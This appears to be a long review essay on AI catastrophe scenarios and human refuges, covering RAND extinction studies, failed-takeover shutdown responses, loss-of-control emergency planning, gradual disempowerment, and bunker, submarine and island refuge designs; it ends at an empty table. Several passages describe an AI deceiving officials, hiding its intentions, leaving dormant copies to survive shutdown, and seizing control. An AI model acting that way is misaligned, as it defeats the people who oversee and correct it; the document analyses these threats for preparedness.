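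The RAND report found nuclear war to be the least plausible route to human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction by this route.

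Disease worried the team more. If everyone on Earth caught a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the people it infected, 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people would survive. The team thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, the disease would have to kill 99.99995%.

The 800,000 survivors would be less secure than one might expect from the total, because they would be scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, and a village of 500 would probably have none. People who never caught the disease could matter more. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, about 8 million more people would survive, many of them together in communities that had isolated themselves.

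The RAND team considered these isolated communities the main obstacle to extinction. It thought AI could probably help cause a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the people the pandemic had not reached. By then, the power stations and data centers that AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down for lack of staff. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

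The third case was deliberate heating of the planet, which the report calls malicious geoengineering. The team did not think faster warming from carbon dioxide would kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, although it says AI's role in causing it is unclear. Someone would have to manufacture the gases on a huge scale without international monitors noticing.

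The implications of these results for refuges fit Beckstead's classes fairly well. Many people would survive a nuclear war even without refuges, and if the planet stayed too hot for centuries, any store of food would run out. An isolated group could make the difference between extinction and survival only in the pandemic.

The team also listed four things an AI would need in any of the three cases. It would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Overall, he judges that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but he does not rule it out. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases,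 better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety, and he opposes halting AI development.

The study is informative about three methods but offers little on any others. It notes that an adversary could combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. Its claim that extinction would have to be intentional also applies only to the three cases, and leaves out the industrial expansion that Greenblatt and MIRI describe, in which nobody has to intend human deaths.

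### Whether the AI is already in control

Critics of the RAND study argue that an AI, like most conquerors, would not begin by trying to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 soon after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI might seize control after killing relatively few people, or persuade people to hand it over. It could then kill everyone else by any means and over any length of time, and could pay or order people to do work that RAND thought would require robots.

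RAND's team and its critics make different assumptions about who controls the world when the killing starts. RAND's team assumed that people were still free to notice, hide and resist, and that the AI's supplies of power and parts were failing, so delay would help the survivors. The critics assume that the AI is already in control and can maintain itself, so it would benefit from delay. The positions are closer than they seem, because RAND's list of requirements includes control of physical systems and the ability to run without people. An AI that met both requirements before it killed anyone would be in the position the critics describe.

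If RAND's assumption holds, a refuge's residents need enough food to outlast machines that are breaking down, but no amount of food is enough if the critics' assumption holds.

Neither assumption describes present systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current AI could not cause humanity to lose control. The article adds that AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways that resemble the feared behavior on a small scale.

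### Four disasters short of extinction

An older paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that public debate focuses on mild harms such as unemployment and on human extinction, with little attention to outcomes in between. AI researchers' "p(doom)" figures, their personal guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, also obscure this middle range. Axios points out that some of these figures refer to extinction, while others include collapse or a loss of control.

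The middle of the range contains the disasters for which refuges and recovery measures might be useful. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Disaster | Who survives | How long the danger lasts | What blocks recovery | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed takeover | Most people, unless the shutdown starves them | Until no working copy of the AI remains | Fear of restarting networks and power | Food, medicine and power that don't need the internet |
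| AI-assisted pandemic | People who avoid infection and some who recover | Months to years | Loss of skilled workers | Sealed refuges, protective equipment, written instructions |
| Nuclear war that AI helps to start | Most people at first, then those who can get food | Several years of poor harvests | Hunger and lost trade | Food stores and ways to make food with little sunlight |
| Loss of power grids or vital AI systems | Nearly everyone at first | Days to years | Services that need one another to restart | Manual backups, spare parts and trained staff |

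#### A takeover that fails

A failed AI takeover could still kill a great many people, and the measures that stopped it might kill more people than the AI did. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how governments might respond to an AI that is working against them by targeting the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. At the lowest of three severity levels, they would isolate particular systems and monitor them more closely. At the highest, they would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

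In a later RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered even more drastic steps: a worldwide internet shutdown, specialized AI tools that would fight the rogue system, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. All three could fail and could do serious damage. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also disable hospital equipment and the controls of water pumps.

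It is hard to say when the emergency would end. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and start again when people reconnected them, so he wants governments to remove the threat before they relax any restrictions. But governments might never be sure that they had removed it, and people would die every week that the electricity stayed off. People in cities could go hungry even though the country's power stations were intact, because its leaders were afraid to turn the power back on.

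RAND has rehearsed the early part of such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. The players had to diagnose the attack and recommend a response to the president. Such exercises are evidence of how officials might decide, but they cannot show how a real AI would behave.

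A small group in a bunker would contribute little after a failed takeover, since most people would still be alive. Supplies of food, medicine and electricity that did not depend on digital networks would help far more. Gruetzemacher adds that preparing these supplies would make leaders more likely to order a shutdown in time, because they may delay until it is too late if they expect it to kill millions rather than cause manageable harm. He also thinks a credible threat of shutdown would make an AI less confident that a takeover would succeed.

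If he is right, such preparations could help people keep control as well as survive, but nobody has tested the argument. An AI that could hide its intentions might avoid giving leaders any reason to act, and leaders who thought a shutdown would do little harm might order one on a false alarm.

#### A pandemic made with AI's help

In RAND's disease scenario, an AI stays active and hunts for isolated communities. A terrorist group that used AI to help make a pathogen probably could not do the same. Its members would be exposed to the disease, and the laboratories and transport they relied on would stop working. Remote islands and closed-off villages would have a much better chance of surviving such an attack than the one in RAND's scenario.

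The danger to a community would end when infected people stopped arriving and the pathogen had died out nearby. That could take months, or years if the disease returned in waves or persisted in animals. A refuge would need supplies for that period and a safe way to find out when the danger had ended. It would also have to close before anyone infected entered, which is why Jebari wanted permanent staff.

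A pandemic leaves buildings, machines and farmland undamaged but kills people who know how to use them. If half the operators at a water plant died, the others might keep it running with a printed manual and some hurried training. If 99% of a region's people died, the survivors might have only the manual to learn from. Refuges and recovery measures therefore complement each other in a pandemic, and a refuge that housed engineers, nurses and farmers would be more useful than one that housed whoever could pay.

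Most effort still goes into prevention. According to Axios, a RAND report outlined nine strategies to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The better surveillance Vermeer calls for would help detect an outbreak, whoever started it.

#### A nuclear war that AI helps to start

According to The Sociable, the RAND report considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI could deceive the officials who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or an AI could gain unauthorized control if safeguards were weak. In the first case, a faulty AI that people trusted could lead to war without being hostile.

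The survivors would face the same food crisis as survivors of any other nuclear war. Most people live far from likely targets and would survive the first day, but people in countries that import food or fertilizer might then go hungry even where soot did not spoil the local harvest. Food stores, cold-tolerant crops, and factories that can make food with little sunlight would address the shortage.

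A faulty warning system that caused the war would pose no further threat once the missiles had landed, but a misaligned AI that started it on purpose might still be running on surviving computers and might go on deceiving governments. However, if that AI depended on human industry, it would have harmed itself badly, because the war would damage the power grids, chip supplies and data centers it needed.

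The RAND report warns that a much smaller and poorer humanity would be more vulnerable to later natural disasters, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived. Recovery measures reduce this risk by shortening the time people spend in that condition. Speed therefore matters more than Hanson allowed when he treated a delay of many thousands of years as unimportant.

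#### Loss of power grids or vital AI systems

A disaster can also begin with an unintended failure. Electricity supports communications, which support transport, finance and emergency services, and all of these help keep the electricity running. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this can become a loop in which engineers who cannot communicate take longer to repair the grid, and the longer outage disables more of the communications. A country may still have the equipment and the experts but be unable to bring them together.

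AI adds a new kind of dependence. One of the neglected scenarios in the older classification of AI risks is "late-stage AI halting", in which an AI that does much of the world's work stops. Suppose a port has used AI to schedule ships and cranes for ten years. If the AI fails, the cranes still work, but the people who used to schedule them have retired and nobody has kept their procedures. The same problem could discourage people from switching off an AI that had started to misbehave. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization may still have the legal authority and physical means to disable a system but no workable alternative to it.

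Nearly everyone would survive the first days of such a failure. Deaths would rise as water, medicine and food ran short, and a long enough outage across many countries could lead to collapse. No model or historical case shows how long that would take for systems as dependent on AI as near-future ones may be.

The obvious remedies are independent backups, alternative means of communication and practice in working without the main system. The backups need to be checked for shared dependencies. Two hospitals with different suppliers could still fail together if both suppliers use the same AI model, and a backup generator is of limited use if its fuel company cannot take orders offline. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that such resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life.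 For this type of disaster, recovery measures are close to ordinary good maintenance, and they also help in blackouts and cyberattacks unrelated to AI.

### Disempowerment without a disaster

Gradual disempowerment involves no event for people to shelter from. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that many individually sensible decisions to delegate work to AI could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or change AI systems' goals, even while humans kept formal authority.

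Anyone who went into a refuge anyway would have even less influence than the people outside, and stores of seeds and tools would go unused in a well-fed society.

Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, along with failures in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee. For accidents he proposes "circuit breakers," automatic limits like those that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. These suit the fast failures, but a slow transfer of authority may never cause a change sudden enough to trigger one.

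Sienicki and Sienicki suggest other protections, such as keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and decision rights that people can actually use. These partly overlap with recovery measures. Engineers who practice running a grid by hand are preparing for a blackout, and they also make it possible to take the grid back from an AI. A manual locked in a vault helps only with the blackout, because it gives no one the practice or authority to use it beforehand.

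### Preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one

Sienicki and Sienicki have a way of showing how these cases fit together. Their paper, published in October 2026, distinguishes a catastrophe from the permanent outcomes that may follow it. Let *C* be an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Let *E* be any of three permanent outcomes, namely extinction, a collapse from which recovery is impossible, and permanent disempowerment. *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three, given that the catastrophe happens. Then

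P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Prevention lowers P(*C*), while refuges and most recovery measures raise *Q*. The last term covers permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment.

The paper gives no estimates, but invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, *Q* is 80%, and the last term is 3%. The total risk is then 2% plus 3%, or 5%. If better preparation raises *Q* to 90%, the total falls to 4%, but even perfect preparation would leave the 3% from gradual losses.

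Because *Q* requires people to avoid all three outcomes, saving lives does not always raise it. If only 200 people in a refuge survived a lasting takeover, humanity would escape extinction but not permanent disempowerment, so *Q* would be unchanged. After a pandemic or a failed takeover, the same 200 people would be free to rebuild, so saving them could raise *Q*. The formula also counts the three outcomes as equally bad, which someone who values the 200 lives for their own sake has no reason to accept.

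A change in *Q* can also mislead, because a low *Q* may only mean that people have already prevented the milder disasters. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe and that people recover in 8 of them, so *Q* is 80%. A new safeguard then prevents 6 of the catastrophes, including 5 from which people would have recovered. People recover from 3 of the remaining 4, so *Q* drops to 75%, even though permanent losses have halved from two futures to one.

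The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it cannot show that refuges work. It is useful because it makes people specify which term a measure is supposed to change. The paper also cautions that prevention and recovery often depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, an attack that disabled a country's emergency communications could make a catastrophe more likely and slow the recovery.

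### Government plans for AI emergencies

Governments have only recently begun to plan for AI emergencies. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led to a RAND report (2024) that assessed AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the federal government borrow methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when.

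*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), RAND's most direct study of the problem, found that governments had no common framework for recognizing a loss of control. Detection relied mostly on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, although a model may behave differently during testing. AI companies had not agreed on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also come too late if an AI had already gained control of substantial resources.

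The report recommends a shared definition, regular drills, whistleblower protection, and containment measures that people can use quickly. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

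The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, says that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group on national security, argues that uncertainty about the threats is a reason to prepare to respond quickly and flexibly.

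According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee drafted guidance on security emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guidance is for companies that run such services and is not a plan for feeding a country whose networks are down. For crises that cross borders, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, suggests adapting existing procedures, such as those of the Financial Stability Board for financial shocks, because states can use them without first negotiating a treaty.

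These plans deal mainly with finding and stopping the AI. Gruetzemacher pays more attention to the people who would have to live through the shutdown, and his priorities of food, medicines and backup power are effectively recovery measures, though he does not call them that. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan is useless in the second kind, so for those he recommends only measures taken beforehand to keep control possible, such as physical switches that let people cut the power to energy infrastructure and hardware locks that stop autonomous machines from acting without human authorization.

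## Design studies and real examples of refuges

A refuge against a pandemic has to keep out germs, while one against nuclear winter has to store or grow years of food. People who don't know which disaster is coming have to prepare for both, so most published designs are for general-purpose refuges. These designs differ mainly in location.

### What a refuge needs

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, describe the qualities that would help a refuge succeed. Isolation keeps out the catastrophe and its aftermath. Secrecy protects the residents from desperate people outside. Self-sufficiency lets them stay inside without deliveries, and continuous occupation means somebody is already there if disaster strikes without warning. The refuge should also be easy to reach and pleasant to live in. It should have a way to monitor the outside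 world, enough people to found a new population, and seeds, tools and books for later use.

Some of these qualities conflict. A refuge that is easy to reach is harder to keep secret, and one that nobody ever leaves is hard to staff.

Baum and colleagues treat "surface-independence," or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the ideal. A refuge could achieve it underground, underwater or in space, though space is by far the most expensive option. Jebari scaled up an estimate for a small American lunar base and got roughly $700 billion for a Moon colony of 80 people, plus about $150 billion a year to run it. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to space missions that would fly anyway, but most other designers have proposed refuges on Earth.

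### Food and heat underground

People sealed underground can eat stored food, grow crops or make food chemically. Stored food is simple but bulky. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green allow 5 kilograms per person per day for food, medicine, clothing and spare parts. At that rate, 150 people would use more than 8,000 tons in thirty years. Crops would also freshen the air, but they need either sunlight, which ties the refuge to the surface, or lamps that use a lot of electricity.

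Chemical synthesis makes fats or sugars from carbon dioxide without plants. Baum and colleagues favor it because it uses less energy than growing crops, though they admit the food may be less pleasant. Denkenberger has since worked on the idea with other researchers. *Chemical Synthesis of Food from CO₂ for Space Missions and Food Resilience* (García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues, 2021) found that it was more efficient for long space missions than packaged food or lamp-grown spirulina, an edible microbe. *Power to food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways to make food from carbon dioxide. Synthetic fats and protein from hydrogen-eating bacteria did best, with energy efficiencies above 10%. Synthetic carbohydrates were uncompetitive, so residents would probably still need a store of grain or sugar.

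A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day contains about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy. If a tenth of the electricity used to produce food ends up as food energy, each refuge resident needs about 24 kilowatt-hours a day, or about one kilowatt of continuous power. A refuge for 150 people would need about 150 kilowatts for food alone.

Nearly all of that energy eventually turns into heat, and rock carries heat away slowly, so a sealed refuge would gradually overheat. Baum and colleagues suggest spreading the heat through a network of pipes in the surrounding rock, building near flowing groundwater, or building inside a glacier. Sending the heat to the surface would be easier but would weaken the refuge's isolation and could reveal its location. Digging deeper makes cooling harder because rock warms by about 25°C per kilometer, according to Turchin and Green, who consider bunkers more than a kilometer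 down extremely difficult.

### Jebari's permanently staffed bunker

Jebari's refuge would be a remote underground site, perhaps an old mine, with about 150 residents. He took this number from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed it as the number of stable relationships one person can maintain. The government would draft residents aged 18 to 40 by lottery, as courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. Newcomers would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners would live there too.

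The refuge would have provisions for at least a few decades, and its residents would raise fish and grow vegetables without soil. A small nuclear reactor would supply power. Jebari mentions a Toshiba design that would run for 30 years without refueling. One reason for such a long stay is the cobalt bomb, whose fallout he expects to remain lethal for about 60 years, so supplies for 30 years would not be enough. Half of the radioactive cobalt decays every 5.3 years, which would leave about one part in 2,700 after 60 years.

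Jebari bases his price on a comparison with a submarine, not on a list of parts. The crew of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, ran short of food and oxygen in the early 1990s and suffered from depression and infighting. To reduce such psychological problems, Jebari wants residents to have ample room, gardens, exercise and useful work, and he expects the designers to learn from each year's group.

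He worries that residents might open the doors to look for their families. One possible safeguard is a temporary lock that closes automatically when, for example, the stock market collapses. That trigger would be useless in a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which people enjoy great prosperity until shortly before the attack. Another possible safeguard is a rule that a majority must vote to open the doors.

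The yearly draft also makes secrecy difficult. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but after twenty years there would be about 3,000 former residents. If even one of them had posted a photograph or told a friend, an AI searching through old messages might find the location.

### Submarines as refuges

Turchin and Green argue that nuclear submarines already meet most of the requirements for a refuge. They make their own power, oxygen and fresh water, can survive nearby nuclear explosions, and are cut off from computer viruses most of the time. Cold seawater carries away the reactor's heat. Submarines are also built to hide and, unlike bunkers, can move.

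The cheapest proposal is to have existing military submarines double as refuges. Navies would recruit more women, teach crews how to survive after a catastrophe, and load seeds, books and a few tons of equipment. More ambitious proposals are to convert an old submarine, build a new one, or build a giant "ark" for thousands of people. The table compares the paper's preliminary estimates with those for Jebari's bunker.

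| Design | People | Time without outside supplies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebari's bunker | 150 | A few decades | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Military submarines with an extra mission | About 1,000 in all | 4 months | $1 million to $100 million |
| One converted submarine | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One giant "ark" submarine | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
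| About ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same fleet, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

These prices are rough. Elsewhere, the paper says the ark could cost as much as $100 billion. It also gives $6 billion as the price of one of the US Navy's newest missile submarines, so $2 billion looks low for a purpose-built refuge, even one without weapons.

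The authors examine the American Ohio class in most detail. Each of these submarines has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles that weigh 59 tons each, or 1,416 tons in total. If the same weight of supplies replaced the missiles and each person used 5 kilograms a day, the supplies would last five years, ten times the duration in the table for a converted submarine. The calculation considers only weight. Packed food takes up more room per ton than solid rocket fuel, so less than five years' worth might fit.

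Eating less would not extend the stay by much, because the authors think a submarine could go no more than about five years without an overhaul in port. Hulls corrode, sea life grows on them and machinery breaks. The same weight of food would last about forty years on 600 grams of dry rice a day, which provides about 2,100 kilocalories. The longest known stay underwater is about three months. Submarines also use up chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air, although newer methods may avoid this.

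Turchin and Green estimate a 1% to 10% chance that submarine refuges would secure human survival, depending on the event. They disagree with Beckstead about how narrow the range of useful cases is, using asteroids as their example. Asteroids 10 kilometers across are about thirty times rarer than those 1 kilometer across, and those 100 kilometers across are about thirty times rarer again. If submarines are needed only for the middle size, they would help in about 3% of these impacts, and only 0.1% would be too destructive for them. The same figures imply that submarines would be unnecessary in 97% of impacts. An intelligent adversary might not follow this pattern, and Turchin and Green say that submarines could never protect people from a malicious superintelligence.

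Refuges and ordinary shelters have different aims. *Those Magnificent Men and their Atomic Machines* (2013), a history blog, describes a study of converting retired American submarines into blast shelters for $60,000 each. The Navy had fewer than fifty suitable submarines, which could hold 13,800 people in total. That was too few to be worthwhile for civil defense, so the idea went no further. A refuge for 13,800 people, however, would be much larger than Jebari's.

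### Islands

An island can feed people for much longer than a submarine can. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for one that is thousands of kilometers from any large settlement and has a harbor, preferably no airport, and between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. It should also have fertile land, fresh water, a source of energy, and high ground in case of tsunamis. They think only a few of the world's approximately one million islands would qualify.

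One of their favorites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. About 45 people live there at a research station, 3,000 kilometers from the island of Réunion, and the round trip by ship takes 28 days. The archipelago has sheep, sheltered inlets and mountains, and strong winds around Antarctica might delay the arrival of ash or fallout from the north. However, it has no large trees, so survivors might never leave if they had no other way to build ships.

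New Zealand is at the other extreme, with 4.7 million people in the paper's table. The paper suggests it could maintain roughly mid-twentieth-century technology on its own, which would make it far more useful for recovery than a research station. During a pandemic, it would also have to turn away planes full of refugees, and the paper proposes blocking the runways.

Islands have worked as refuges from disease. According to Turchin and Green, New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu because of their quarantines. Islands are also a good place to wait out lingering contamination or a long famine, since people can fish and hunt seabirds. But migrating birds can carry flu, infected people can arrive by ship, and a short, violent disaster such as a large tsunami can overwhelm an island. Turchin and Green therefore suggest combining refuges. A submarine could carry people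 through the worst of the disaster and then dock at an island with a bunker and stores.

They do not estimate the cost of preparing an island. They expect a refuge built from scratch to be extremely expensive, but think that storing seeds, books and data on islands where people already live could be cost-effective.

### Shelters against pathogens

A shelter that only has to keep out germs can be much simpler, because it doesn't need to be deep underground or have blast doors. Fans can draw air in through fine filters and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air flows out through any leaks.

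The Effective Altruism Forum's reading list *Refuges* includes a December 2024 estimate that materials for a shelter against mirror bacteria might cost as little as $10,000 per person. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. Materials for 150 people would cost $1.5 million, less than a thousandth of the price of Jebari's submarine. The estimate excludes labor and is not evidence that the seals and filters would hold for years.

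The same list includes a bioweapons shelter project launched in 2022 and two initiatives from 2025: Survival Sanctuaries, introduced in February, and the Global Resilient Anticipatory Infrastructure Network, which the Odyssean Institute described in a July report.

### Shelters that already exist

Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, partly because many people already have access to some kind of shelter. The largest system he describes is in Switzerland, which by one count has 300,000 shared bunkers, with room for its 7.6 million people and a million more. They hold basic fuel and enough food for four and a half months. A 1978 law requires owners of new residential buildings to include a fallout shelter or pay a fee, and people who build single-family houses usually pay the fee.

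These figures date from 1986 to 2011, so they may no longer be accurate. The bunkers would protect people well from a nearby explosion and the most dangerous weeks of fallout, but they would not hold enough food for several years of poor harvests.

At least nine countries have bunkers to keep their governments running. The United States spent billions of dollars on its network during the Cold War, and much of it is still secret. One of these bunkers, built for members of Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, was secret until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Officials might not reach a bunker in time if missiles were on their way. The occupants might also be poorly suited to starting a new population. Mount Weather, another American site, was initially an all-male facility, for example.

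Some submarine crews are always at sea, so they need no warning. Turchin and Green count 130 to 150 nuclear submarines worldwide and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any moment. When they wrote in 2017, the crews included very few women, and the submarines carried supplies for only a few months.

### Private bunkers

Private bunkers vary widely in size and price. Beckstead reports that one American company, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010. The company said they could support 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Another company, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by 2012 and promised a year's supply of food.

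Technology executives' shelters have attracted the most attention. For *Apocalypse now?*, Baxter interviewed Ron Hubbard, whose company designed Mark Zuckerberg's bunker in Hawaii. Hubbard says that it covers about 2,000 square feet and cost perhaps $2 million, compared with a rumored cost of more than $50 million, and that it is labeled a storm shelter on the plans. The investor Peter Thiel wanted to build a bunker-like shelter in New Zealand, but the local council rejected his application in 2022 on environmental grounds. In Kansas, $3 million buys an apartment in a former missile silo with concrete walls nine feet thick.

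Hubbard's business has grown quickly since 2020. In 2025 he told Baxter that a housing development near his Texas factory had 86 new homes, each with its own bomb shelter. His larger bunkers can provide filtered air for 30 days. That might be long enough for a riot or the worst of the nuclear fallout, but a pandemic could last for years.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who has advised wealthy people about such plans, told Baxter that survival depends on the neighbors surviving too, because otherwise they will eventually break in. An owner can hire guards, but then has to trust them. Jebari would avoid this problem by drawing residents from the general public and keeping the refuge far from cities.

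### Largely uncontacted peoples

The people best prepared to live without industry may be those who have never depended on it, such as the peoples Beckstead mentions who have had little or no contact with outsiders. They know how to find food without machines or trade, and their isolation protects them from new diseases.

The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, are an extreme case. They attack anyone who approaches, and they apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green think they might carry on unchanged if everyone else disappeared. But there are probably fewer than a hundred of them, and one outbreak could kill them all.

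Outsiders could not easily turn these communities into better refuges. Many lack resistance to common diseases, so a team that delivered seeds and manuals might also bring a deadly infection. These peoples have also made clear that they want to be left alone.

### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to study refuges that operated during a global disaster. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) defines a pandemic refuge as a place that avoids significant harm from the disease. Such a refuge can be an ordinary country or state.

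They compared official case numbers on January 18, 2022, in three groups of places: the ten most populous countries, ten island nations that earlier research had rated as promising refuges, and the Australian states and territories with at least 100,000 people. They then studied the two places with the fewest cases per person, China and Western Australia. In VICE's *Future Remnants of Humanity Can Seek Refuge in Australia and China*, Baum said China stood out because it had kept the virus under control despite its size and its populated borders with many countries.

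| Place | Official cases per 100,000 people | Estimated infections per 100,000 people | Official deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 1,358 | 0.39 |
| Western Australia | 49 | Not given | 0.34 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 632 | 1.08 |
| United States | 19,553 | 98,556 | 254.90 |
| India | 2,726 | 142,366 | 35.27 |

The estimates include unreported infections, and India's exceeds 100,000 because some people caught the virus more than once. Outside observers have questioned China's official figures. Even so, the estimated infection rate in China was about 70 times lower than in the United States.

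China and Western Australia had very different politics and geography. China is authoritarian and densely populated, and it has the world's longest land border. Western Australia is a democracy with about 2.7 million people, and desert separates it from most of the country. Baum and Adams point out that both had centralized decision-making, strong group loyalty, the ability to close themselves off, and a strong desire to keep the virus out.

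Both places relied on more than their borders. When two people who had crossed from Myanmar brought the virus into China, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents. Western Australia had strict quarantine rules before the pandemic, partly to protect its farms and wildlife. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* describes a 697-day border closure, during most of which the virus did not spread in the community.

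The study chose its cases because they succeeded, so it can show that success was possible, but not how often places that try the same methods fail or which of the shared features caused the success. A centralized government also helps a country enforce a bad policy.

#### Why trade matters

Baum and Adams call China and Western Australia "open" refuges because both kept trading. Western Australia, where mining accounts for 47% of the economy, continued to export iron ore. A "closed" refuge would allow no outside contact.

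An open refuge can help people outside, but its success is poor evidence that a closed one would work. Western Australians could still import medicines, fuel and machine parts, so they never had to make these things themselves or live for years on stored supplies. They could also wait for vaccines because laboratories elsewhere were still working. If a disaster shut down most of the world's factories, this trade would stop, and any ship that did arrive might bring the disease.

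COVID-19 was also mild compared with the disasters that refuges are meant for. At the time of the study, it had killed 1.9% of people with confirmed infections, while SARS killed about 11% in 2003. A deadlier disease might make people more willing to stay isolated, but it could also kill or disable the staff running the quarantine.

The more contagious Omicron variant soon strained both places. Western Australia opened its border in March 2022, by which time most residents had been vaccinated and the benefits of isolation had shrunk. China kept its policy, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai caused food shortages that spring. China abandoned the policy in December 2022, and the virus spread rapidly. Baum and Adams had already suggested that an open refuge might not keep out a pathogen as contagious as Omicron.

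The Society for Risk Analysis' press release *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) presents the study as evidence that refuges are a viable concept. According to the paper itself, however, the pandemic offers at most limited support for refuges against other kinds of catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can test a refuge in advance

Some critics object that nobody can know whether a bunker works until the catastrophe happens. The owner may have run the generator and slept there for a weekend, but has probably never sealed the doors for two years with everyone inside. Filters also age, fuel goes bad, and the engineer who understood the water system may retire. A fault that would soon draw complaints in an ordinary product may go unnoticed in a bunker for decades.

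One proposal is to build underground facilities that a town uses every day, such as greenhouses, a clinic and a water treatment plant. The income would pay for repairs, and daily use would expose faults while there was still time to fix them. But people would come and go, so a slow-acting pathogen could get in before anyone noticed it. Crews could work in isolated shifts of one to three months, as on oil rigs, but each new shift would still need to quarantine.

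Daily use might also reveal different faults from those that would matter in a catastrophe. A water plant that runs perfectly for twenty years because a supplier replaces its pumps might still fail without that supplier. Supporters of testing reply that long, realistic trials can uncover many such problems. They cite Biosphere 2, where many of the failures appeared fairly early.

The objection is weaker for bunkers built for short stays. Most real bunkers only need to keep people alive for a few hours or weeks, and an owner can test that by shutting the doors for a month. Jebari's refuge would be tested constantly because people would live in it. Submarine crews test their air, power and discipline on every patrol, but the five-year stay that Turchin and Green propose would be about twenty times as long as the longest known patrol.

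Tests against a hostile AI are harder to design. A government could hire experts to look for its refuge, and if they found it, the hiding place was bad. The government would learn much less if they failed, because a superintelligence might use methods the experts had never considered.

### What each kind of refuge can withstand

The judgments below are rough and assume that each refuge works as intended.

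| Refuge | Pathogens | Fallout | Famine | Looters | A searching adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
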